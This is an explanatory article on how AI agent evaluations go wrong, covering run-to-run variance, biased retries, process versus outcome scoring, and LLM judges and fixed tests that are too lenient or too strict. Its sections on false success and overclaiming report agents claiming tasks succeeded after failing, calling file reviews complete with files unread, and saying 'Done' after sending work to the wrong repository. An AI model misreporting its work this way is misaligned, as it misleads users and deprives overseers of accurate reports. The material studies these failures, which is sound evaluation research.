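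To see how often the result depends on the run, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many tasks an agent would solve at least once in five attempts, and how many it would solve all five times. If an agent solved a task in c of its ten runs, five runs drawn from those ten include at least one success with probability 1 − C(10 − c, 5) / C(10, 5), and all five are successes with probability C(c, 5) / C(10, 5), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging these probabilities over the tasks gives the figures below for two of the combinations.

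| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on a single attempt | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Solved at least once in five | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Solved all five times | 15.5% | 49.1% |

Subtracting the last row from the one above it shows that DeepSWE-preview would pass at least once and fail at least once in five attempts on 37% of tasks, compared with 27% for Devstral-2, the stronger model. On these tasks, a single failure is weak evidence that the agent can't do the job, and a single success is weak evidence that it will succeed again. Today's leading models are much stronger than either and may vary less on this benchmark, but they take on longer tasks, where Bjarnason and colleagues expect small differences to have more chance to grow.

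The same figures show why a rerun is a poor test of whether the environment was at fault. DeepSWE-preview fails 65.6% of single attempts. Allowing four more attempts after each failure would turn 28% of those failures (18.5 percentage points) into successes. An operator who excused every failure that disappeared on a rerun would excuse all of these, though the environment caused few if any of them.

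Averaging several complete passes gives a steadier score, but detecting small differences takes many passes. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation in this study, each agent needs about nine passes for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 passes.

### What retries hide

Retries can make an unreliable agent seem reliable. Suppose an agent fails one time in three, independently each time. If an operator reruns each failure up to twice and records only the best result, the agent appears to succeed 1 − (1/3)³, or 96%, of the time. But a third of users who ask it once will see it fail, and the chance that it succeeds on all three of three attempts is (2/3)³, or 30%.

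The right figure depends on how the agent is used. For tools that need only one working solution, such as a coding assistant that proposes several patches and keeps one that passes the tests, Anthropic recommends measuring how often at least one attempt succeeds. For customer-facing agents, it recommends measuring how often every attempt succeeds. In both cases, operators should rerun a task only if they have separate evidence of an environment fault, such as a killed container, and they should report how many runs they replaced.

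Even retries limited to real errors can bias a score. UK AISI gives the example of a bug in the agent that only certain inputs trigger. Those inputs get extra attempts, and so more chances to succeed than the others. The institute advises checking afterwards whether the results of retried runs differ noticeably from the rest.

Interruptions at random moments can still bias results, because they are more likely to hit longer runs. If interruptions come every m seconds on average, a request that takes t seconds has a probability of 1 − e^(−t/m) of being cut off. In *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, Grabowski simulated interruptions on 100,000 short literary works that a DeepSeek model had written. The interruptions came every 31 seconds on average, enough to stop 10% of requests. They hit 7% of the haikus, which took about two seconds to write, and 31% of the novel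 chapters, which took almost 12. After he replaced each interrupted text with a fresh attempt, repeating until one finished, the average length had fallen by 19% and there were 22% fewer chapters.

An agent stuck in a loop runs longer than one that is doing well, so a random interruption is more likely to hit it. Restarting interrupted runs would therefore give failing runs more second chances than successful ones, which would raise the agent's score. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 avoid this problem by resuming an interrupted request where it stopped. Restarting is safe only when the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on the run's length or on how well it was going.

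### Scoring process and outcome separately

On live websites, these filters often can't show whether the agent or the environment was at fault. The operator can't reset an airline's site to its earlier state, and a login wall produces no error code. Rosset and colleagues instead built an LLM judge, the Universal Verifier, that gives every run two scores. The process score rates how well the agent worked under the conditions it met, and the outcome score is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user's goal was achieved.

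The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. In earlier versions, one step both wrote and scored the criteria, and the criteria tended to suit whatever the agent had done. The verifier then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and awards points. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that turn out to apply.

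One task was to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or to report that there were no flights on the chosen dates. The agent earned 2/2 points for running the search, 7/7 for establishing that flights existed, and 1/4 for reporting the seat price, which gave it a process score of 10/13, or 77%. If there had been no flights, the verifier would have dropped the last criterion, and the same work on the other two would have scored 100%.

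Agents lose process points only for things they could have controlled, such as choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, inventing facts, skipping steps or giving up after one failed attempt. They lose none for a login wall or a sold-out flight. The verifier also judges each step by the information the agent had at the time, so an agent doesn't lose points again at every later step for one early mistake.

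If an airline's site blocks the agent and the agent clearly reports this, the run counts as a process success and an outcome failure. If the agent books the right flight through another permitted site, the run succeeds on both scores. If the agent falsely claims to have booked the seat, it loses process points for the false claim and fails on outcome.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of web runs. They also tested two older judges: WebVoyager, which reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge, which reads a few selected screenshots and the list of actions. Each cell below gives the share of failed runs the judge missed, then the share of successful runs it wrongly flagged.

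| Judge (underlying model) | In-house labels, 140 runs | External labels, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 45% / 24% | 60% / 12% |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 10% / 44% | 28% / 18% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier missed by far the fewest failures, but it wrongly flagged almost a third of the successful runs as failures. On the in-house set, it still made fewer errors of each kind than either older judge using the same model. On the external set, WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 raised fewer false alarms but missed more than three times as many failures.

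The external labels also favour the verifier, because the annotators saw its verdicts before giving their final answers. The verifier flagged 62% of the runs that were labelled successful before the annotators saw its verdicts. Of the 34 individual outcome judgments that annotators later changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, but changed the judgment after the verifier's output showed that there was a cheaper car in the results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation, so the true false-alarm rate is probably between 31% and 62%.

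The process score, which excuses failures caused by the environment, is harder to judge than the outcome score. People often disagree about whether an agent did all it reasonably could. Before seeing the verifier's output, pairs of annotators agreed on process with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45, compared with 0.57 for outcome. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.)

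### The user still has no ticket

An obvious objection to excusing the environment is that the user asked for a result and didn't get one. An operator who reported only process scores could describe a service as working well while many users didn't get what they asked for, and readers couldn't infer the outcome rate from the process rate. On WebTailBench, a set of about 600 web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 passed 63.5% of tasks on process but only 39.9% on outcome. Blocked tasks don't account for the whole gap, since a run needs only 80% of the points to pass on process and may still end in a wrong answer.

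Rosset and colleagues reply that the two scores measure different things. The outcome score shows whether the user still needs help, and the process score helps show whether a better agent would have made a difference. With a single score, a login wall that stops a booking would either raise no alarm for the support worker who has to find the user another ticket, or raise a false one for the engineer deciding whether to retrain the agent.

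Another objection is that coping with faults is part of an agent's job. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that agents in real use meet timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses that controlled benchmarks leave out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure how well agents handle such faults by running the same tasks with and without injected faults. They divide the success rate with faults by the success rate without them and cap the result at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% with faults would score 0.75. If an operator excused every run that contained a fault, an agent that gives up at the first timeout would look as good as one that retries or finds another tool.

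The Universal Verifier addresses part of this problem by deducting points when an agent gives up after one failed attempt. But an agent that reports a genuine block and stops can earn the same full process score as one that books the flight elsewhere. Only the outcome score separates them, so an operator who wants agents to look for alternatives has to keep counting outcomes, even on runs where the agent did not cause the block.

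## The case for suspicion: judges that pass failed runs

Many failed runs are never flagged because the agent reports success and the judge agrees. The operator then has no reason to wait for the agent to recover or to ask whether the environment was to blame. False alarms usually get checked because somebody has to deal with them, but nobody has a reason to check a missed failure, so a refund, for example, may never arrive. Engineers who worry most about missed failures argue that judges are much worse at catching bad work than their overall accuracy suggests.

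### Early evidence from single answers

The concern that LLM judges miss errors predates most of today's agents. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to find errors in 900 answers written by GPT-4 and Llama 2. On two of the three tasks, two versions of GPT-4 flagged only 7% to 13% of GPT-4's faulty answers. Human experts, working on a smaller sample, flagged 86% to 96%. Stronger models generally had higher precision but lower recall. Llama 2 70B flagged about 80% of the faulty answers on the same two tasks, but it flagged correct answers almost as often, so its high recall is little evidence that it could tell the two apart.

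Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a similar imbalance when 14 models judged feedback on students' Python programs. Most judges wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the good comments but caught fewer than 25% of the bad ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were bad, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad comments (53.5%) but also wrongly flagged 16.2% of the good ones. Pooling the judges helped only a little, as rejecting a comment whenever at least four of the 14 objected caught 30.9% of the bad ones.

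In both studies, the judge could read everything it had to assess, but the decisive evidence about an agent's run may be in a database that the judge never sees.

### How often agents report success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani measured false success in 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the required one, and 1,730 runs failed that test.

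Advani sorted these failures by the agent's last message. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run with the opposite pattern counted as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
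|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

Overall, there was about one false success for every 13 runs that really succeeded. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning often included arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

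The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can check independently whether a fix worked. But telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where the customer can do this, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

Advani then looked for the same behaviour on AppWorld, using older agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on anyone's choice of phrases. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (76%) were recorded as "success". Another 1,042 runs by the two agent designs in the analysis stopped without recording a status, and counting them all as failures would lower the share to 49%. Either way, the agents' reports were unreliable, since 71% of the 2,014 runs they recorded as successes had failed.

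More recent models also make false claims about their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The tasks were feasible, but Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates probably overstate the problem in easier work.

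A sample of ordinary work gives a lower but still substantial figure. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Some of these claims are minor, such as a wrong count of to-do items, so a false claim does not always mean a failed task. Others hide a complete failure to deliver, as when an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" but had sent the work to the wrong repository.

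Lenient grading during training may be one cause of this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's misreporting of its own actions to graders that had favoured attempts that merely looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

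### How judges handle false success

Advani tested whether LLM judges could tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. Five models read a sample of runs under five prompts and gave a verdict and a confidence score for each run. The first prompt showed the whole run. The others removed the agent's closing message, removed everything the agent had written, added a checklist, or asked the judge to work through the run turn by turn. Three judges also received the task's full specification, including the list of expected actions. The table gives the AUROC for the main variants.

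| Judge | Whole run | No closing message | No agent text | With specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |

No combination exceeded 0.65, and the checklist and the turn-by-turn instructions made no consistent difference. The sample contained only about 100 runs of each kind, so gaps of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

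Advani argues that judges pass failed runs because they read confident closing language as evidence that the task is done. On a failure scale from 0 to 1, three judges scored runs that ended with an admission of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended with a confident claim. This is weak support on its own, because an admission is good evidence of failure and should raise the score. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims and left the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 (24%) of the 45 cases with explicit signs of failure.

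Wording therefore sways some verdicts, but it can't be the whole problem. Removing the closing message raised AUROC for four judges and lowered it for the fifth, and the best result was still only 0.64. Missing evidence may matter more. Advani cut each tool's response to 300 characters in the text version of the runs. If the judges read that version, they may not have had the details needed to compare an agent's actions with the expected ones.

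Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence of whether they recognise failure, because all 200 runs had failed, half with a false claim and half with an honest one. A judge that confidently recognised every failure would have given all the runs similar scores, which would put its AUROC near 0.5.

### A word counter that did better

A much simpler program outperformed the judges on tau2-bench. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives extra weight to rarer ones, and learns from labelled examples which of them accompany false success. On tasks absent from its training data, two versions reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83. One version took about a millisecond per run, while an LLM judge took about four seconds.

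The program depends heavily on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or vice versa, the better version averaged only about 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to 0.83, so an operator would first have to find and label a fair number of failures.

Advani calculates that if people reviewed the riskiest 10% of runs, the word counter would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. In the same test, 50% of the word counter's flags and 58% of the judge's were correct, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the word counter's runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could catch only 22% of the false successes. Comparing each method with random picks is fairer. The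 word counter's flags were correct about seven times as often as random picks, and the judge's about 1.3 times as often, so the word counter still does clearly better.

Part of its advantage may come from how Advani labeled the runs. A run counted as a false success only if it contained a confident phrase and no apology or offer to transfer the customer, but the successful runs were not filtered this way. A program could therefore separate the two groups partly by spotting confident phrases, without learning anything about failure.

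In Advani's checks, a human annotator agreed with the labels in 91.5% of 200 failed runs. This confirms that the agents did claim success, but not that the comparison with successful runs is fair. Advani also removed the program's 30 most useful words and phrases, which lowered its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, but the program still had more than 1,800 others to use, probably including many with similar meanings.

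The most informative check removed the closing message, which the labels came from, and the AUROC was still 0.924. The useful signal is therefore spread through the run, but some of it may only identify the task. An AUROC of 0.924 is close to the program's results when the same tasks appear in training and testing, which lets it learn which tasks agents usually fail. On new tasks, the same version of the program fell from 0.94 to 0.83, so the check would be more convincing if it were run on new tasks.

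The AppWorld replication does not use closing phrases. Its labels come from the recorded status, and the program's only input is the sequence of calls the agent made to each app. The program scored 0.95. But every run in this test had failed too, so the program was separating false claims from honest ones, not finding failures among successes.

These doubts weaken the conclusion that counting words finds failures better than asking a judge. They don't affect the evidence that false success is common, because the benchmark's check showed that the runs had failed.

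### Results from other judges

Advani's choice of runs also made the test unusually hard for the judges, because it left out honest failures, where the agent's own words reveal the problem. The ceiling of 0.65 therefore applies to only about a third of all failures.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a judge on tau2-bench and included the honest failures. The judge used the same model as the agent and saw at most the last eight messages, up to 300 characters of each. On retail tasks, it flagged 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 successful ones (17%). On airline tasks, it flagged 25 of 41 failed runs (61%) and 7 of 17 successful ones (41%).

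For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC equals (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2, which is 0.72 for retail and 0.60 for airline. The retail figure is higher than any of Advani's, although this judge read less of each run. Including honest failures probably explains much of the difference. A cheap judge can catch many failures, but this one still passed about two in five failed runs.

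Poor judges can also be too harsh. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) had a small open model, Mistral-24B, judge 660 runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It called 99% of them failures. About 90% had in fact failed, so its accuracy would have looked respectable, but its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.43. Naagarajan and Streif note that success on this benchmark depends on the final state of the database, and that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-over as a failed one. When the transcript doesn't show whether a run succeeded, a judge can wrongly pass it or wrongly fail it.

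Newer models do better when they can search the full record of the agent's work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the record of everything before it, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the sound ones. When they gave the same model a list of common kinds of false claim and had it check each claim against the record, it caught 87.0% and wrongly flagged 2.2%. One report said a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The model noticed this error only with the added guidance.

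These rates are for single claims, so they don't show how many failed runs such a judge would catch. The same researchers wrote the guidance and the labels, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model what they counted as unfaithful. Still, a leading model of late 2026 missed two in five false claims when asked a simple question, even with access to the evidence.

A newer model does not always reduce both kinds of error. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge, the judge missed far fewer failures but raised more false alarms. Published scores can still depend on lenient judges. WebVoyager's own judge passed 90.6% of the benchmark runs by an agent built on GPT-5, while the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. The verifier's strictness may explain part of that gap, since it wrongly fails about a third of good runs.

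### A judge inside a working product

A benchmark judge only has to give a verdict, but in a product, other software has to act on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, changes the customer's cart, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. An LLM judge scores each test conversation, and a separate release gate decides whether the conversation passes. The conversations came from a test program that deliberately produced many difficult situations, not from real customers.

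In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them (22%). With so few problems, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged none.

The first batch is part of the second, so these results aren't two independent tests. The overlap also means the gate can't have flagged the two captured problems, because it passed all 100 conversations. Those problems presumably came from a separate log, which records a case whenever the judge gives a low score.

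Zhang, Wang and Lei found that the system did best on defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It did worse on defects visible only across several turns. For example, a customer might ask for the price of a coffee, ask two questions about caffeine, and then say "just confirm my order". To spot an error, the judge has to check what the agent offered three turns earlier. In another test, a customer with dairy items in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply has no basis for flagging a problem there.

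The ratings behind this pattern are rough, from "medium" to almost none, and don't include measured recall for each defect type. They also suggest that the number of turns is not the only thing that makes a defect hard to catch. The system rarely caught wrong prices, even though a wrong price appears in a single reply, because the judge has to check it against the cart. Defects seem harder to catch when the judge must compare the agent's words with something else.

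### Failing to notice, record or act

The judge logged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations (57%), so its result of 0 out of 23 doesn't mean it noticed nothing. The gate still passed all 220. A defect can get through such a system because the judge doesn't notice it, the scoring form has nowhere to record it, or nothing acts on the record.

The failure to act is the clearest of these. The gate never used the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule in the test program. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note. A perfect judge attached to this gate would also have scored 0 out of 23, so that figure can't show how well language models recognise failures.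 The figure also can't be corrected statistically, because a gate that never flags a defect gives no information about how many there are.

The judge also had no suitable category for some failures. It could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. None of these criteria covers an order placed without confirmation or an item that appears in the cart by mistake. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes about such problems under brand voice. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across the study belonged to categories missing from the scoring form. Even if the gate had used the scores, an engineer looking for cart errors would have had to search the notes on brand voice.

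It is much less certain how often the judge detected the defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that it often did and that the rest of the system discarded its observations. But they sorted the 125 notes by keyword and did not match them with defects that people had confirmed. In a separate check, two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Between them, they found defects in 16 different conversations, or 20%.

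If that sample is typical, the judge wrote notes on almost three times as many conversations as the annotators found faulty. People miss defects too, as the disagreement between these two shows, but many of the notes were probably false alarms. Zhang, Wang and Lei propose adding the missing categories and letting a low score or a note fail a conversation. These changes would fix how defects are recorded and acted on, but unless the notes become more accurate, the gate, which blocked no faulty conversations, could start blocking many good ones.

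## The opposite complaint: graders that fail good runs

A strict grader, which operators who distrust lenient judges usually want, can reject work that a user would gladly accept. These rejections make an agent look worse than it is, and training the agent on them discourages methods that work. Engineers who raise this complaint mostly blame fixed tests, which are programs that compare an agent's answer, code or final state with a requirement written in advance. State checks are one kind of fixed test.

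### The first broad comparison with experts

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, measures how well graders agree with people. It contains 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks by agents built on four models. Six researchers who specialise in web agents judged whether the runs had succeeded. Where two of them labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules.

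With success as the positive class, the rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The judge with the highest precision, GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The rules therefore raised false alarms on 44% of successful runs, and the judge on 17%.

Counting the missed failures also requires the number of good runs. The success rates in the paper imply that 295 of the 1,106 test runs succeeded. The rules passed 165 of these, or 55.9%. Those 165 were 83.8% of all the runs the rules passed, so the rules passed 197 runs in total, including 32 that had failed. The same calculation gives the judge's figures in the table.

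| Grader | Good runs wrongly failed (of 295) | Failed runs wrongly passed (of 811) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 130 (44%) | 32 (4%) |
| GPT-4o judge | 50 (17%) | 106 (13%) |

The two graders were almost equally accurate, at about 85% and 86%, with 162 and 156 mistakes. But most of the rules' mistakes were false alarms, while most of the judge's were missed failures. The other 11 judges also raised fewer false alarms than the rules, wrongly failing 10% to 29% of the good runs.

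Lù and colleagues ranked the judges by precision because they were mainly thinking of training, where accepting a bad run does more harm than losing a good one. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed had actually failed. However, ranking by precision favours strict graders. The rules would have come first by a wide margin despite rejecting 44% of the good runs.

Precision is a poor guide to how good an agent is. The experts' labels give a success rate of 27%, compared with 18% for the rules and 32% for the judge. The rules wrongly failed 8% of the good runs on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, but 46% on WebArena, which uses copies of everyday websites, and 62% on WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena.

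The rules were stricter on some agents than on others, which distorted comparisons between them. On WebArena, the experts gave a success rate of 42.3% to the agent built on GPT-4o and 33.3% to the one built on Qwen2.5-VL. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reversed the order. The GPT-4o judge also put the Qwen agent slightly ahead, at 52.6% against 50.0%, because it was especially lenient toward that agent.

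### How a fixed test rejects correct work

Some tests accept the right answer in only one form. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence saying the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

Code tests can require details that the task never mentioned. SWE-bench takes each problem from a real report about a software project and the change that resolved it. The agent receives the report and the old code, but not the tests. Its solution must pass the tests that accompanied the human developer's change, as well as older tests that check that the rest of the software still works. The developer wrote the new tests to check one particular change, so other valid solutions may fail them.

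OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In one task, the agent has to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that it reads type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The human developer's solution happened to include a new function called "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without adding a function with that name fails with an import error.

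The other task comes from a change that fixed three separate problems in one mathematical function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed that problem and failed because of the other two.

Rerunning the agent may clear a timeout, but it won't expose an over-specific test. The test will reject the same valid solution every time, so the agent will seem consistently unable to do the task.

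### How many coding tests are faulty

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be free of these flaws. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and it kept 500. For the new audit, it selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

| Main defect | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
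|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other defects | 5.1% |
| Any serious defect | 59.4% |

Tests with either of the first two defects can reject a solution that meets every requirement in the description. These defects affect 75 tasks, or 54% of the audited tasks but only 15% of the full benchmark. OpenAI sometimes says that 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but that figure includes the 5.1% with other defects, which OpenAI does not describe.

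The audit could not show whether the tests are too strict more often than too lenient. OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work and unlikely to find ones that accept bad work.

The strict tests could still explain many of the remaining failures. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score on the benchmark was 80.9%, which left about 96 tasks unsolved, and 82 tasks had serious defects. But the two groups are not the same, because models pass some of the defective tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes. A faulty test can therefore favour an agent that saw the original solution in training over an equally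 capable one that did not.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken ones (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five engineers to each task, and found 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

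This audit also looked for the opposite defect, tests that check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without these tasks, 23% and 25% of the benchmark, respectively, still have defects that mostly put good solutions at risk of failing: over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The split is approximate because the engineers often found several defects in the same task.

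Neither audit gives a false-alarm rate, because agents can pass a broken task. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks those models passed must make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Many of those tasks may have tests that check too little, and in other cases a model may have guessed the missing requirement. To find the false-alarm rate, people would have to review the rejected solutions one by one, as the experts did with the runs in AgentRewardBench.

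### LLM judges that are too strict

An LLM judge can recognise that a full sentence contains the right answer, so it should avoid some of these mistakes. But judges can also be too strict, even when they are given the correct answer. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, checked 100 verdicts from each of three judges on whether a model's answers to school maths problems matched the answer key.

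GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10% of answers and wrongly accepted none. Gemma-2-27b wrongly accepted 15% and wrongly rejected none. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly accepted 4%. All of these errors involved units, so the judges probably differed in how strictly they treated units, not in their ability to compare numbers.

Whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient can also change with the task. On general-knowledge questions, Gemma wrongly accepted only 4% and wrongly rejected 1%. GPT-4o was harsh in the maths test but lenient when Rosset and colleagues used it in the WebVoyager judge.

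These models are now old, as are the judges in the original AgentRewardBench study. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer ones on 292 runs from the same benchmark, of which 92 had succeeded and 200 had failed. Each judge gave a probability of success, and a run passed if the probability was at least 50%. Converting the published precision and recall gives these error rates:

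| Judge | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 35% | 7% |
| Kev-4B | 12% | 22% |

The three leading companies' models in this table were far stricter than GPT-4o was in the original study. Opus 5.5 was about as strict as the benchmark rules, but it ranked good runs above failed ones better than any other judge, with an AUROC of 0.933. Kev-4B, a small open model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and no written reasoning, was lenient.

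The newer judges mostly differed from GPT-4o by missing fewer failures and raising more false alarms. They were not clearly more accurate overall. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 each misjudged about 16% of the runs, compared with 14% for GPT-4o on the full test set.

The comparison isn't exact, because the runs and prompts differed. Subramanian also cut the text of the final page to 12,000 characters and the agent's reasoning at each step to 400, and gave the judges no screenshots. A careful judge may fail a run that lacks evidence of success, so some of this strictness may come from the shortened record. The lack of screenshots alone can't explain it, since the GPT-4o judge had none either.

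### Strict and lenient judges on the same runs

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gave judges much more to look at. Its benchmark uses screen recordings of people doing desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves following each one. A recording counts as a good run when shown with its own instruction and as a failed run when shown with the other. In one failed run, the person competently designs and exports a logo containing a pentagon, but the instruction asks for a triangle.

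Some judges received the screenshots and actions all at once, while others worked as agents and used tools to search the record. The table shows results on the harder part of the benchmark, which has 227 good runs and 301 failed ones.

| Judge | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all at once | 43.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 28.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, all at once | 14.1% | 52.8% |
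| Qwen 3.6 35B, all at once | 4.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, all at once | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 24.7% | 34.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 35B had almost the same average accuracy across good and failed runs, 68.6% and 69.5%, when they received everything at once. But GPT-5.5 raised nine times as many false alarms as Qwen, which missed almost three times as many failures. GPT-5.4 mini was lenient like Qwen, although it comes from the same company as GPT-5.5.

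When GPT-5.5 used tools to read the run, it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer failures. Qwen 3.6 27B became four times as likely to fail a good run when it used tools, and it caught only a few more failures.

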